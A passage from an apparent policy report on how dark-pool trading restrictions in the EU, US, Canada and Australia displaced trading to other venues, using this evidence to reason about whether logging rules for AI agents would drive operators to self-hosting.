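Lawmakers had hoped that more lit trading would give better prices. Johann and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between buying and selling prices or in the number of shares on offer, and some signs that prices became slightly less efficient. Investors seem to have expected an improvement, because the suspended shares rose by about 0.25% relative to the others when ESMA published the list. Those shares lost the whole gain once the ban took effect.

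The ban barely affected the institutions that had relied on dark pools. Neumeier and colleagues reconstructed more than 58,000 large orders and found no significant change in what these investors paid to trade. Before and after the ban, sending an extra tenth of an order to dark pools was associated with a saving of about £97 on a £1 million order. During the ban, sending an extra tenth to periodic auctions was associated with a saving of about £117, so investors who switched gave up little.

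Zhang and Ibikunle reached a different conclusion about the wider market, finding that the suspensions made shares harder to trade and that periodic auctions offset only part of this effect. The evidence on where trades went is firmer than the evidence on whether the market got better or worse.

### Periodic auctions in shares without a ban

In 2018 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded that the cap was unlikely to be the whole explanation for the boom in periodic auctions, because auction volume had grown almost as much in shares that were not suspended. The FCA looked at the 350 largest London-listed companies on Cboe, an exchange operator that ran about 90% of the country's periodic auctions. Daily auction volume in suspended shares rose from £9.0 million before the cap to £30.9 million afterwards, a 3.4-fold increase. In the other shares it rose from £3.2 million to £10.1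 million, a 3.2-fold increase.

The comparison depends on what we assume would have happened without the cap. If both groups would have grown at the same rate, auctions in the suspended shares would have reached £28.4 million a day, and the cap added only £2.5 million. If both would have grown by the same amount in pounds, auctions in those shares would have reached £15.9 million, and the cap added £15 million. Growth rates are especially unreliable here because auction volumes had been tiny a few months earlier.

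The end of the suspensions is more informative. In September 2018, small dark trades became legal again in most of the suspended British shares. Neumeier and colleagues report that within a month, periodic auctions fell from 3.4% to 1.6% of trading in those shares but stayed at 1.4% in shares that had never been suspended. A general fashion for auctions can't explain a sudden drop in only one group, so the cap must have been responsible for a good part of the auction trading while it lasted.

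However, the auctions kept some of their growth. In the formerly suspended stocks, their market share stayed at about three times its level before the ban, and dark pools recovered only about three-quarters of what they had lost. ESMA's *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) describes the same pattern across the EU. In suspended stocks, the auctions' share of trading on venues rose from under 1% in January 2018 to 4.35% in July, then fell to 2.28% by February 2019. In stocks that were never suspended, it peaked at 1.2%.

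ESMA also asked the industry to explain the growth. About a quarter of the 33 respondents said the main reason was avoiding the cap. Others said that they liked the midpoint price, or that auctions protected them from faster traders. Several respondents ran such auctions and had an interest in giving these reasons, but the trading that stayed in the auctions after September suggests that the reasons were at least partly true.

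The cap may also have caused part of the growth in periodic auction trading of shares that were not suspended. A broker that connects to a periodic auction because of a ban in one share can then use it for every other share. If many brokers did this, the unsuspended shares were a contaminated comparison group, and all of these studies understate the cap's effect.

ESMA then addressed the substitute, these auctions, in an October 2019 opinion on how the transparency and pricing rules apply to them. ESMA (2019) presented the opinion as a response to shortcomings in the auctions' design. Europe's federation of stock exchanges had already warned that tighter restrictions might send trading to internalisers and dark venues, where less information is disclosed. The federation's members compete with those venues, but the danger was real because most of the trades had already moved once.

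### Closing one dark pool and leaving the others open

Irvine and Karmaziene, in *Competing for dark trades*, found that traders hardly switched from one dark pool to another, though one might expect them to do this even more readily than they switched to auctions. Their study covers 141 suspensions under the 4% cap, at 17 venues between 2018 and 2022. Each suspension closed a single pool to small trades in a share while the other pools stayed open.

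At the start of a suspension, dark trades under the two waivers made up a median of 5.23% of all trading in the share. Six months later the figure was 2.79%. After allowing for general trends, Irvine and Karmaziene estimate the fall at slightly more than half. The true fall was steeper, because ESMA's figures cover the previous 12 months, and at the end of a six-month suspension half of those months are from before it began.

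Traders could have moved to other dark venues. The average share in the sample was available at 19, although only two or three handled any trades in it. During a suspension, other pools became more likely to admit the share, but the number that traded it did not increase. The second pool gained noticeably only where at most two pools had been active, and it picked up just 7% of the volume that the first had lost. Where more than two had been active, the second pool's volume fell slightly.

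About 12% of the lost volume went to internalisers. This figure is rough because it rests on data published twice a year and is only weakly significant. Lit markets may have gained a similar amount, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The destination of the remaining three-quarters is unknown. Irvine and Karmaziene have no separate figures for periodic auctions or block trades, so the displacement share for these suspensions could be anything from about 12% to nearly 90%.

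### Why traders left dark pools but didn't switch between them

The two results are compatible because they concern different substitutes. Johann and colleagues measured movement from dark pools to other kinds of venue, while Irvine and Karmaziene measured movement between dark pools. A dark pool is useful to a trader only if someone else there will take the other side of the trade.

A fund that wants to buy through a dark pool needs a seller in the same pool at the same time, and it can't see whether there is one. While one pool dominates trading in a share, both sides know where to go. Once that pool closes, each has to guess where the other went. If a buyer and a seller each pick one of n equally attractive pools at random, the chance that they meet is 1/n, which falls from 100% with one pool left to 20% with five. Brokers can improve the odds by trying several pools in turn, but the calculation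 still shows why the only visible movement occurred where a single active alternative remained, and why a longer list of alternatives didn't help.

An internaliser avoids this problem by taking the other side of the trade itself. Periodic auctions need both a buyer and a seller, but in Britain nearly all of them ran on one platform, so traders knew where to look for a counterparty.

Irvine and Karmaziene's second explanation is that the ban was too narrow to justify the trouble of switching. It covered one share for six months, and traders could keep using the same pool for everything else. Access fees were probably a minor obstacle, since large brokers already had connections to all the pools. Both explanations fit the data, but the lack of counterparties better explains the difference between shares with two active pools and shares with more.

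The need for a counterparty protects some rules on AI agents much more than others. If a marketplace required every agent to carry an identifier, an unidentified agent could leave, but it would find few buyers or sellers elsewhere until many others left as well. The furniture importer's freight agent, by contrast, can run on a server in the importer's office and still email the same shipping companies and pay through the same bank, so the importer doesn't have to wait for anyone else to move. The low rate of switching between dark pools is therefore no reason to expect that logging rules will cause little self-hosting.

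### The single cap since October 2025

ESMA concluded in its 2020 review that MiFID II had not fully achieved its aim of making trading more transparent. ESMA had considered abolishing both waivers, which would have made the cap unnecessary, or allowing them only for orders above a minimum size. Most respondents opposed abolition.

The EU eventually simplified the cap. ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025) announced a single limit, which applies only to trading under the reference price waiver and is set at 7% of a share's total EU trading over the previous 12 months. The separate limit for individual venues was removed. When a share exceeds the cap, use of the waiver in that share is suspended for three months. The first suspensions under the new rule began on 14 October 2025. Cboe's European exchange rejects any order that would use the waiver in a suspended share,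 as FX News Group's *Cboe Europe to implement changes to Volume Cap Mechanism* reported. Britain had already removed the double cap from its law through the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

Dropping the venue limit makes sense if Irvine and Karmaziene are right that closing the leading pool removes most small dark trading in a share anyway. They predict that each share will still have one prominent dark pool under the new rule.

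That prediction will be harder to test than it would have been under the old double cap, which required ESMA to publish each venue's volume in each share. Irvine and Karmaziene built their study on those figures. The new results, described in ESMA's *Volume Cap Mechanism*, give only a share's total trading and the percentage that used the waiver across the EU. ESMA has also left out data from some firms because of serious reporting problems. Its suspension files list the shares suspended under the new cap and the dates, but researchers will need data from the venues or a commercial provider to find out where trading in those shares went.

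## Separating a rule's effect from a trend: off-exchange trading in the United States

The European studies compared shares suspended from dark pool trading with shares that could still trade there. Researchers cannot make that comparison for Rule 611, the best-known American trading rule, because the SEC applied it to every exchange-listed share. The SEC adopted the rule in 2005 as the centrepiece of Regulation NMS, a package of rules to modernise share trading, and wanted it to reward investors for displaying their orders. Over the next two decades, off-exchange trading grew from well under a third of share volume to about half.

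That sequence alone does not show that the rule was responsible. A logging rule for AI agents could be wrongly blamed in the same way. If self-hosting rises after the rule takes effect, it may have been rising anyway because open-weight models were getting better.

### Off-exchange trading and dark pools since 2005

Dark pools handle only about a third of off-exchange trading, so the two need separate figures. The longest off-exchange series comes from SEC staff, who count Nasdaq-listed and NYSE-listed shares separately. *Let There Be Light* (2026), a report from the New York brokerage Rosenblatt, covers all shares together for 2025, and *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026), from the large trading firm Virtu, does so for spring 2026.

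| Period | Off-exchange share of volume | Dark pools' share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 29.4% (Nasdaq-listed), 13.0% (NYSE-listed) | – |
| 2009 | – | About 8% |
| February 2014 | 38.6% (Nasdaq-listed), 34.6% (NYSE-listed) | – |
| 2024 | 47.0% | – |
| 2025 | 50.61% | 17.74% |
| January 2026 | 51.9% (Nasdaq-listed), 47% (NYSE-listed) | – |
| March 2026 | 46.5% | – |
| April 2026 | 48.9% | – |

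The long-run comparison is approximate because the 2005 and 2014 figures cover only brokers and venues that displayed no orders, while the later ones cover all off-exchange trading. The figures in the dark-pool column are even less comparable. The 2009 figure, from the SEC's 2010 consultation, excludes dealers who fill orders themselves, whereas Rosenblatt counts single-dealer platforms as dark pools. Some of the apparent doubling since 2009 therefore comes from the change in definition.

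The other 32.87 percentage points of off-exchange trading in 2025 consisted of retail orders filled by wholesalers, trades that brokers arranged by hand or filled with their own money, and off-exchange trades at the closing price. Treating the half of US trading that happens off-exchange as if it all happened in dark pools would overstate the dark pools' share almost threefold.

Off-exchange trading was back below 50% in March and April 2026. It gained another 1.27 points in July, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026), but a few months of rises or falls don't establish a new trend.

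The off-exchange share can also rise without any trades leaving the exchanges. Average daily volume rose by 44.62% in 2025 to 17.58 billion shares, according to the annual review in Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes*. Applying the market shares to the total volumes shows that exchange volume grew from about 6.4 to 8.7 billion shares a day, while off-exchange volume grew faster, from about 5.7 to 8.9 billion. A regulator who saw the share of self-hosted agents rise would similarly need the totals before concluding that any agents had moved to self-hosting.

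Trading on exchanges has also become less transparent. In early 2015, the median exchange executed 16.0% of its stock volume against hidden orders, about half the 2025 share. In December 2025, hidden orders on exchanges accounted for 11.09% of all US share volume, and dark pools accounted for another 17.90%.

### How Rule 611 works

Rule 611 bars a "trade-through", which is a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. It requires exchanges, dark pools and dealers to have written procedures reasonably designed to prevent such trades during regular trading hours.

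WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives an example. Exchange A displays shares for sale at $29.99, and a buyer's order arrives at Exchange B, where the best offer is $30.00. Exchange B can't fill the order at $30.00 while the cheaper offer is available, so it has to either send the order to Exchange A first or cancel it and leave the broker to try elsewhere.

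Suppose the buyer's broker sends the order to a dark pool instead. The pool doesn't display orders, but it may fill this one at $29.99, because that price is no worse than Exchange A's. The seller who displayed the $29.99 offer, and so set the price for everyone, may get no trade, because Rule 611 protects the displayed price but doesn't guarantee a trade to the investor who displayed it.

Dark venues often use this freedom. According to Rosenblatt, 37.24% of off-exchange volume in December 2025 traded exactly at the best public price, and another 19.05% at the midpoint. A stricter "trade-at" rule would require venues either to improve on the displayed price or to let the displayed order trade first. The SEC later tested such a rule on smaller companies' shares.

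The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, and only for a "round lot", traditionally 100 shares. If Exchange A has 100 shares for sale at $29.99 and 5,000 more at $30.01, the rule protects only the 100 shares at $29.99.

The rule's exceptions help large traders and fast ones. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader can buy a large block at a worse price while sending orders to take every better-priced protected offer elsewhere. Another exception allows a trade if its price would have complied at any moment in the previous second. The SEC included it because quotes could change faster than venues could check them.

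### The case that Rule 611 moved trading off exchanges

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, arguing that the rule had made trading more fragmented. Because the rule protects the best quote on any exchange, however small, brokers have in practice had to connect to every new exchange, directly or through another firm. A new exchange therefore earns revenue from data and connections even if few people trade on it. Eight exchanges handled these shares in 2005. By June 2026 there were 17, ten of them with less than 2% of the market each, according to the retail broker Robinhood.

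Displayed orders are now spread thinly across those exchanges, which makes a fund's large purchase easier for other traders to detect. Institutions can reduce this risk by trading in dark pools, so the rule could have pushed them towards the trading it was meant to discourage.

The SEC doesn't go quite that far. It notes that hidden trading rose even though the rule aimed to get more orders displayed, and it blames the rule for part of the fragmentation. The claim that Rule 611 indirectly caused more hidden trading comes from commenters, including Nasdaq, which argued that the rule had left lit markets competing only on speed and fees. Nasdaq has an interest in this explanation because it loses business to off-exchange venues. The mechanism is still plausible for institutions, but much less so for retail orders, which rarely need hiding.

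Between 2014 and 2026, the off-exchange share of trading rose by 13.3 percentage points in Nasdaq-listed shares and 12.4 in NYSE-listed ones, although Rule 611 was in place throughout. A one-off rule change would normally cause a shift that levels off. However, the SEC's mechanism could work slowly, because each new exchange spreads orders a little more thinly, so the timing doesn't settle whether the rule caused the rise.

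The earlier period is less useful than it first appears. Before Regulation NMS, a trade-through rule already covered NYSE-listed shares but not Nasdaq-listed ones. If the new rule, Rule 611, pushed trading off exchanges, Nasdaq-listed shares should have changed more. Their off-exchange share rose by only 9.2 percentage points between 2005 and 2014, against 21.6 for NYSE-listed shares. The difference-in-differences calculation used in the European studies would give minus 12.4 points, as if Rule 611 had kept trading on exchanges.

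That result isn't credible either, because the comparison group was also changing. Over the same period, the NYSE was moving from a trading floor to electronic trading and losing market share in the stocks it listed. Some commenters attribute the move to electronic trading to Rule 611, the rule under study, which protected only quotes that a computer could execute immediately.

### Rival explanations

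Retail trading is probably the most important alternative explanation for the growth in off-exchange trading. Retail brokers send most orders that can trade immediately to wholesalers, which often pay for them. Retail investors have become much more active since 2005, and Rosenblatt attributes the record volumes of 2025 to their trading and to volatile prices.

More retail trading can raise the off-exchange share without anyone changing venue. Suppose retail investors account for 20% of all trading and do 90% of their trading off exchanges, while everyone else does 30% off exchanges. The total off-exchange share is 42%. If retail investors grow to 30% of all trading and nobody changes habits, it rises to 48%. These numbers are invented, but the six-point increase is larger than the actual increase in 2025. Anyone studying agents would have the same problem if, for example, hobbyists who had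 always hosted their own agents became a larger part of the market.

Fees also favour off-exchange venues. An exchange may charge a trader who accepts a displayed price up to 30 cents per 100 shares, or $1,500 on a purchase of 500,000 shares. In 2024 the SEC voted to cut the limit to 10 cents, but the change had not taken effect by June 2026. If fees are an important reason for trading off-exchange, the off-exchange share of trading should fall after the cut, other things being equal.

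Off-exchange venues can also trade more readily at fractions of a cent, while exchanges mostly quote in whole cents. The SEC gives this as one reason off-exchange trading has grown. Cboe, an exchange operator, blames a companion rule to Rule 611 that discourages an exchange from displaying a buying price equal to another exchange's selling price. Cboe argues that this keeps an artificial gap between the two prices, which lets off-exchange venues offer better prices inside the gap.

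The effect of automation is harder to separate from the rule's. In 2005 an exchange could take up to 30 seconds to answer an order from another exchange. Software now searches many venues almost instantly, so a broker loses little time by trying several dark pools before an exchange. Rule 611 encouraged firms to build these connections, but the SEC concedes they might have built them anyway.

Low-priced stocks can distort the figures because market share is normally measured by the number of shares traded rather than their dollar value. An investor with $1,000 can buy 2,000 shares at 50 cents but only ten at $100. A burst of retail interest in very cheap stocks could therefore raise the off-exchange percentage of trading even if little money was involved.

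Recent data count against this as the main cause. In July 2026, shares priced below a dollar fell from 12.90% of volume to 6.82%, yet Rosenblatt found that off-exchange venues gained market share. Similarly, in December 2025 these shares' portion of volume was 4.85 percentage points lower than a year earlier, but the off-exchange share had risen over that year.

Rule 611 clearly allowed off-exchange trading to grow, since it let dark venues match displayed prices. It probably also contributed by fragmenting the market. No one can say how much of the growth it caused, because there was no similar group of stocks without the rule. If the SEC had first applied the rule to a random half of all stocks, researchers could have made a reasonable estimate.

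### The dispute over repeal

The SEC adopted Rule 611 in 2005 by a 3–2 vote, according to WilmerHale. Paul Atkins, one of the dissenters, is now its chairman. His commission argues that brokers already have a duty of "best execution", meaning they must seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for a customer. Modern software makes good prices easy to find, so on this view the rule adds cost without much protection.

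Bank of America told the SEC that connecting to a new exchange costs it about $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year in maintenance. The SEC expects repealing the rule to save the industry between $22.8 million and $45.6 million a year on system maintenance, after one-off costs of $40.9 million, according to *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (Chmiel, 2026).

Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, asked the SEC to keep the rule. It called the savings small for a market of this size and argued that without the rule, brokers could more easily bypass better displayed prices. It said more orders would then go to dealers and alternative venues, and investors would have less reason to display orders. Citadel Securities might gain business from this shift, which makes its objection more persuasive than a similar one from an exchange, though the firm also trades heavily on exchanges.

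SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers and investment banks, doubted that brokers would see the savings, because a broker that disconnected from a small exchange might still need that exchange's data to show that customers got good prices. SIFMA wants regulators, before they repeal the rule, to explain what best execution would require. Some participants in the SEC's public discussions said that nobody could enforce the best-execution duty as it stands.

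SEC staff looked at trades outside the rule's scope, including trades before and after regular hours, and found that at most 2.4% took place at worse prices than the best displayed quote. This suggests brokers mostly avoid worse prices even when the rule doesn't apply.

But the staff also looked at expensive shares for which someone had displayed a better price in an "odd lot", an order too small to qualify for protection. On exchanges, 1–5% of trades took place at a worse price than the odd lot's. Off exchanges, the figure was 11–19% among trades of more than one share. Missing such a small order may cost a large investor very little, but the gap still supports Citadel Securities' concern that off-exchange venues would use the extra freedom more than exchanges would.

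As a compromise, the SEC could protect quotes only on exchanges above a minimum share of trading volume, an option Citadel Securities prefers to full repeal. Based on trading data from September 2025 to February 2026, a 1% threshold would leave seven exchanges with protected quotes, and a 2% threshold would leave six. This would address most of the complaint about tiny exchanges while keeping the rule where most displayed trading takes place.

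The comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and Rule 611 was still in force in early December. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects repeal in the first quarter of 2027, and that the SEC plans decisions on access fees and market data at about the same time. If these changes happen together, researchers will have as much trouble isolating the effect of repeal as they have had with the rule itself.

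### What regulators still see after a trade moves

Regulators still have a record of the trades that have moved off exchanges. Dark pools and dealers must normally report each trade to a FINRA facility within ten seconds. Virtu's April figure of 48.9% is the share of all volume reported to these facilities.

The public tape marks a dark pool's trades as off-exchange but doesn't name the pool. FINRA publishes each pool's weekly volume in each stock two to four weeks later, along with similar figures for dealers. The delay lets a fund finish buying before competitors can see where the trading took place. Researchers can wait that long, so they could use these figures to track how trading shifts between American dark pools.

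SEC rules also require a dark pool's operator to register as a broker-dealer, join FINRA and file a public Form ATS-N. The form describes how the pool matches orders, which customers can use it, and whether the operator or its affiliates trade there. Pipeline, whose subsidiary secretly traded ahead of customers, operated before this form existed. Had the form been required then, Pipeline would have had to disclose the subsidiary's trading or lie to the SEC.

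The disclosure rules don't cover some close substitutes for dark pools. They apply to a dark pool because it brings together many buyers and sellers. On a single-dealer platform, one firm takes the other side of every trade, so the platform generally doesn't have to file the disclosure form. Rosenblatt names these platforms among the sources of dark-pool growth in 2025. When a trade moves to one of them, the regulator still receives the trade report, but investors lose the public description of how the venue works.

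### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A trade report covers only the final stage of an order. The Consolidated Audit Trail, the central database for US share and options orders, records the earlier stages. The SEC proposed it in May 2010 and adopted the underlying rule two years later, according to SEC Commissioner Uyeda (2023).

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares. The broker sends 20,000 to a dark pool, which fills 5,000. The broker cancels the remaining 15,000 and sends them to an exchange, which fills them all. The public tape shows the two fills as unrelated trades. The broker, the pool and the exchange each report their part to the audit trail, with identifiers that link it to the fund's original order. An investigator can see the whole sequence and check whether anyone who knew about the order in the pool bought shares before the remainder reached the exchange.

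The sequence is only as reliable as the firms' clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two clocks could differ by a tenth of a second and still comply. That is precise enough to reconstruct the fund's purchase, but fast trading firms can react in far less time, so an investigator might not be able to tell which of two firms acted first.

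The database's annual cost grew from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the law firm Katten. Spread over all the shares traded in 2025, the higher figure is roughly half a cent per 100 shares, a small fraction of the maximum exchange fee. This overstates the burden on share trading because the database also covers options, but it leaves out what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

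The dispute has been mostly about who pays. The exchanges and FINRA ran the database, and each had a vote on the committee that controlled its budget. Under a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023, brokers would have paid more than 80% of the cost, according to a SIFMA estimate reported in CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023). Because the exchanges and FINRA would have passed most of the bill to others, they had little reason to economise. A federal appeals court threw out the plan in 2025. The SEC then relaxed some requirements to save money and approved further savings in March 2026.

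The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led opposition to the database, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The association objects that the government can search Americans' trading without a warrant and that foreign hackers could steal the data. Virtu reports that in April 2026 the association warned the Treasury that criminals could use new AI tools, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, to steal it. Theft was a real risk, since the SEC had itself mishandled sensitive data.

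An SEC order in January 2026 ended the reporting of names, addresses, birth years and Social Security numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). Trade groups also want the SEC to destroy the personal data already in the database. The January order seems a reasonable compromise. It slows investigators somewhat, because they have to ask brokers for names, but a thief who copied the database would learn much less about individual investors.

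In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it needed the audit trail at all. On 20 November it proposed repealing the existing rule and replacing the organisation behind the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a contractor, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Congress would pay for the system, and the SEC hopes to cut the annual cost by more than $100 million.

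The 29 exchanges and associations that run the database would lose control of it, but several of them still supported public funding, as did SIFMA and Citadel. Public funding would end the argument between exchanges and brokers, but it would also expose the database to budget cuts in Congress. Comments are open until 25 January 2027, and the present system continues in the meantime.

### A record that follows the trade

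By 2025, about half of all US share volume traded off exchanges, but regulators could still see it because brokers, dark pools and dealers also have to report. When a fund moves an order from an exchange to a dark pool, the record of the order continues at the new venue, whatever the reason for the move. The SEC therefore doesn't need to know whether Rule 611 caused the move to investigate what happened afterward.

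A regulator designing this kind of record should require every firm that handles the activity to add to it. If only the most visible venue has to keep records, users can avoid them by going elsewhere. Covering every firm costs more and collects more sensitive data, as the long dispute over the audit trail shows, so the regulator must also decide early who will pay and whether the record needs to include names.

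This works for shares because investors normally need a registered broker to reach any venue. Some companies now issue shares as digital tokens, which investors can trade through software on a blockchain, possibly without a broker. The SEC acknowledges that such trading raises questions about how its existing rules apply. If a trade involves no broker, dealer or registered venue, nobody is obviously placed to report it. Self-hosted AI agents present the same problem, so a similar record of their activity would have to rely on firms they still need, such as the banks that make their payments.

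## Comparing rules that reduced dark trading: Canada, Australia and the US pilot

In 2016 the SEC tested a different trading rule with a comparison group, which Rule 611 had lacked. The SEC randomly chose about 1,200 smaller companies' shares for new restrictions and left a similar number unrestricted. Canada and Australia had already applied a related rule to all their shares. The rules in all three countries restricted the prices at which dark trades could take place, without closing any type of venue, and each cut the trading it targeted by roughly a third.

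### A minimum discount for dark trades

Before Canada's rule took effect on 15 October 2012, dark orders had to beat the best displayed price, but the amount could be tiny. In a pool called Alpha Intraspread, it could be as little as a tenth of the gap between the best bid and the best offer, according to Foley and Putniņš (2014), in *Regulatory efforts to reduce dark trading in Canada and Australia*. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which then oversaw the country's brokers, set a minimum in its *Provisions Respecting Dark Liquidity* (2012). A dark order had to beat the displayed price by at least one trading increment, which is one cent for most shares, or by half a cent if the bid and offer were only a cent apart.

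Suppose the best displayed bid is $10.00 and the best displayed offer is $10.02. A retail investor who buys 1,000 shares on an exchange pays $10.02 each. Before the rule, a dealer in Alpha Intraspread could sell them at $10.018, saving the investor $2. Under the rule, the dealer can charge no more than $10.01, so the investor saves at least $10.

The dealer had been buying from other retail investors at $10.002 and selling at $10.018, a profit of 1.6 cents a share. Now it has to pay at least $10.01 when it buys and charge at most $10.01 when it sells, so the profit disappears. But a fund that just wants to sell its shares can still get $10.01 in the pool, a cent more than the displayed bid.

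With a wider gap, say $10.00 to $10.05, the rule would have left dealers some profit. But both of Canada's main dark pools responded by allowing small trades only at the midpoint, which removed that profit.

The minimum applied to hidden orders on exchanges as well as to dark pools. Orders for more than 5,000 shares (for most stocks) or C$100,000 were exempt, and so was the hidden part of an "iceberg" order, which displays only some of its size.

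Australia adopted the same minimum on 26 May 2013. Until then, small dark trades could take place at the displayed price, with no discount. ASIC's *Review of recent rule changes affecting dark liquidity* (2014), from the country's markets regulator, objects that this let dark orders jump ahead of displayed orders at the same price. Also on 26 May 2013, ASIC made it easier to qualify for the exemption for large "block" trades. The threshold had been A$1 million for all shares. It stayed at that level for the most heavily traded shares but fell to A$500,000 for a middle group and A$200,000 for the rest.

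### Canadian retail orders return to lit markets

*Regulating Dark Trading* (Comerton-Forde, Malinova and Park, 2016) uses IIROC's records of individual traders' orders to track 92 heavily traded shares for seven weeks before and after the rule took effect. Dark trading fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of the value traded, excluding blocks that brokers had arranged in advance.

Nearly all of the fall was in one pool, whose market share dropped from 4.6% to 0.8%. The other main pool's share stayed at 2.5%. A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from naming the pools, but their descriptions match Alpha Intraspread and its older rival MatchNow.

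The two pools responded differently because different people traded in them. In the pool that shrank, dealers (firms that regularly offer both to buy and to sell) supplied 88% of the volume, and retail investors were on the other side. In the pool that held steady, dealers supplied less than 15%, and most trades matched investors who each had their own reason to trade. Those investors still had their reasons after the rule took away the dealers' profit.

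Before the rule, 27.6% of the retail orders that could trade immediately traded against dark orders on the shrinking pool's marketplace. That share then fell by 18.5 percentage points. The share trading against displayed orders on the same marketplace rose by 13.6 points, and the two other main lit markets gained 3.4 and 1.0 points. Together, lit markets picked up 18.0 of the 18.5 points. Even if the remaining 0.5 points went somewhere less visible, the displacement share for these orders was only about 3%, compared with roughly 70% for the European ban.

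Canadian brokers had few other places to send the orders. An older rule already required them to send most small client orders to a public marketplace, so they couldn't fill the orders themselves or sell them to a wholesaler, as American brokers do. The cheapest lit market was the obvious choice because brokers pay exchange fees out of a flat commission. Its operator also ran the shrinking pool, and began sending unfilled retail orders to the lit market automatically on the day the new rule took effect, which probably accounts for some of the shift.

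Retail investors' share of trading on that market doubled, from about 15% to 30%, and the value of orders displayed at its best prices rose by about 17%. Dealers like to trade with retail investors, who seldom know anything about a company that the dealers don't, so they displayed more orders where retail investors had gone.

To test whether the movement of retail orders caused the increase in displayed orders, Comerton-Forde and colleagues used each share's earlier volume in the dark pool to predict how many retail orders would move. Displayed orders increased more in shares where they predicted more movement. The gap between bid and offer didn't narrow noticeably, but in 50 of the 92 shares it was already at the one-cent minimum more than 80% of the time.

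### Who paid for the extra displayed orders

After the rule, the average saving for retail investors who still traded in the pool rose by C$1.82 a trade, from C$0.63. But far fewer trades qualified, and the total daily saving fell by about C$33 for each company's stock, from C$102. Across all 92 companies, that is a drop of only about C$3,000 a day, spread over many investors.

Retail brokers lost more, because the fee on a typical 350-share trade was 14 cents in the pool and 98 cents on the cheapest lit market. The extra 84 cents was about a tenth of a typical C$7.99 commission. High-frequency traders gained, because the lit market paid them for displayed orders and the pool had paid them nothing.

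The 2016 paper also estimates that large investors' trading costs rose by about 0.19%, or C$1,900 on a C$1 million order. This is the weakest of the results. The records didn't show which trades belonged to the same large order, so the researchers had to infer this from runs of purchases or sales on consecutive days. The abstract of the journal version, *Regulating dark trading* (Comerton-Forde, Malinova and Park, 2018), no longer mentions the increase.

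The higher fees led retail orders to move again, this time from one lit market to another. In May 2013 an exchange operator opened a lit market with "inverted" fees, which favour traders who accept a displayed price over those who post one. Comerton-Forde and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that it attracted many of the retail orders that had once traded in the dark pool.

### Orders sent to the United States

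Canadian brokers could also avoid the minimum by sending orders to the United States, and some later made or considered arrangements to send retail orders to American wholesalers. According to Markets Media, IIROC found that orders sent there commonly beat the displayed price by a tenth of a cent a share or less. On the 1,000-share purchase in the earlier example, that would save the buyer at most $1, compared with the $10 that a Canadian dark pool would have had to offer.

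IIROC took about a year to settle on a response. In *Planned proposal addresses Canadian market competitiveness* (2014), it reminded brokers that trades abroad had to take place on properly regulated foreign markets. According to Comerton-Forde and colleagues, the accompanying guidance effectively banned brokers from selling Canadian retail orders to US wholesalers. The following month, in *Re-Publication of Proposed Dark Rules Anti-Avoidance Provision* (2015), IIROC proposed to extend the Canadian conditions to small orders sent abroad. Under the proposal, a broker could use a foreign market for these orders only if the market displayed orders or gave the client a meaningfully better price.

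IIROC's *Plans to withdraw Dark Rules Anti-Avoidance Provision* then replaced that provision with stricter best-execution duties. A broker would breach these duties by sending client orders in bulk to one foreign market without considering others.

The 3% displacement share leaves all of this out because its data end in November 2012. Comerton-Forde and colleagues understood that brokers weren't yet selling orders to US wholesalers at that point. A study that followed a monitoring rule for agents for only seven weeks could likewise miss companies that took a year to find a foreign provider.

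### Fewer small dark trades and more blocks in Australia

Foley and Putniņš compared the nine months before and after each country's rule. In Australia, small dark trades fell from an average of 18% to 11% of the value traded. In Canada the average fell only from 10% to 8%, though the median fell from 8% to 5%.

Most of the dark trading lost in Australia came from broker-run pools, which had often traded at the displayed price. These pools and the trades that brokers matched by hand together fell from 71% to 37% of small dark trading. One market participant quoted in *Australian dark pool rules shift liquidity back to the lit market* said the pools' share of all transactions fell from 12% to 4%. Centre Point, an exchange-run pool that had always traded at the midpoint, rose from 26% to 51% of small dark trading.

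According to ASIC, small dark trades fell from 14.5% to 10.2% of turnover between the third quarters of 2012 and 2013. Block trades rose from 10.3% to 18.5%, so total dark trading increased from 25.0% to 28.7%. The rule would seem to have failed if judged only by that total.

Some of the small trades probably became blocks. Foley and Putniņš report that the median block size fell from about A$2.1 million to A$0.8 million, below the old threshold, so traders were using the new, lower one. But blocks gained 8.2 percentage points while small dark trades lost only 4.3, so at least 3.9 points of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

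The pattern across companies also suggests that the exemption was not the main cause. Block trading increased for 98% of the 50 largest companies but only 16% of those ranked 201 to 300, even though the threshold for the smaller companies had fallen by 80%. ASIC notes that block trading was already growing before the rules changed, and does not attribute the rise directly to the new rules.

ASIC wanted investors with large orders to be able to hide them, so it didn't see the growth in blocks as a failure. By early 2015, blocks made up 56.9% of dark turnover, according to InvestorDaily's *ASIC reports on HFT and dark liquidity*, while dark trading overall was still about 25–30% of the market.

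### Dealer pools and midpoint pools

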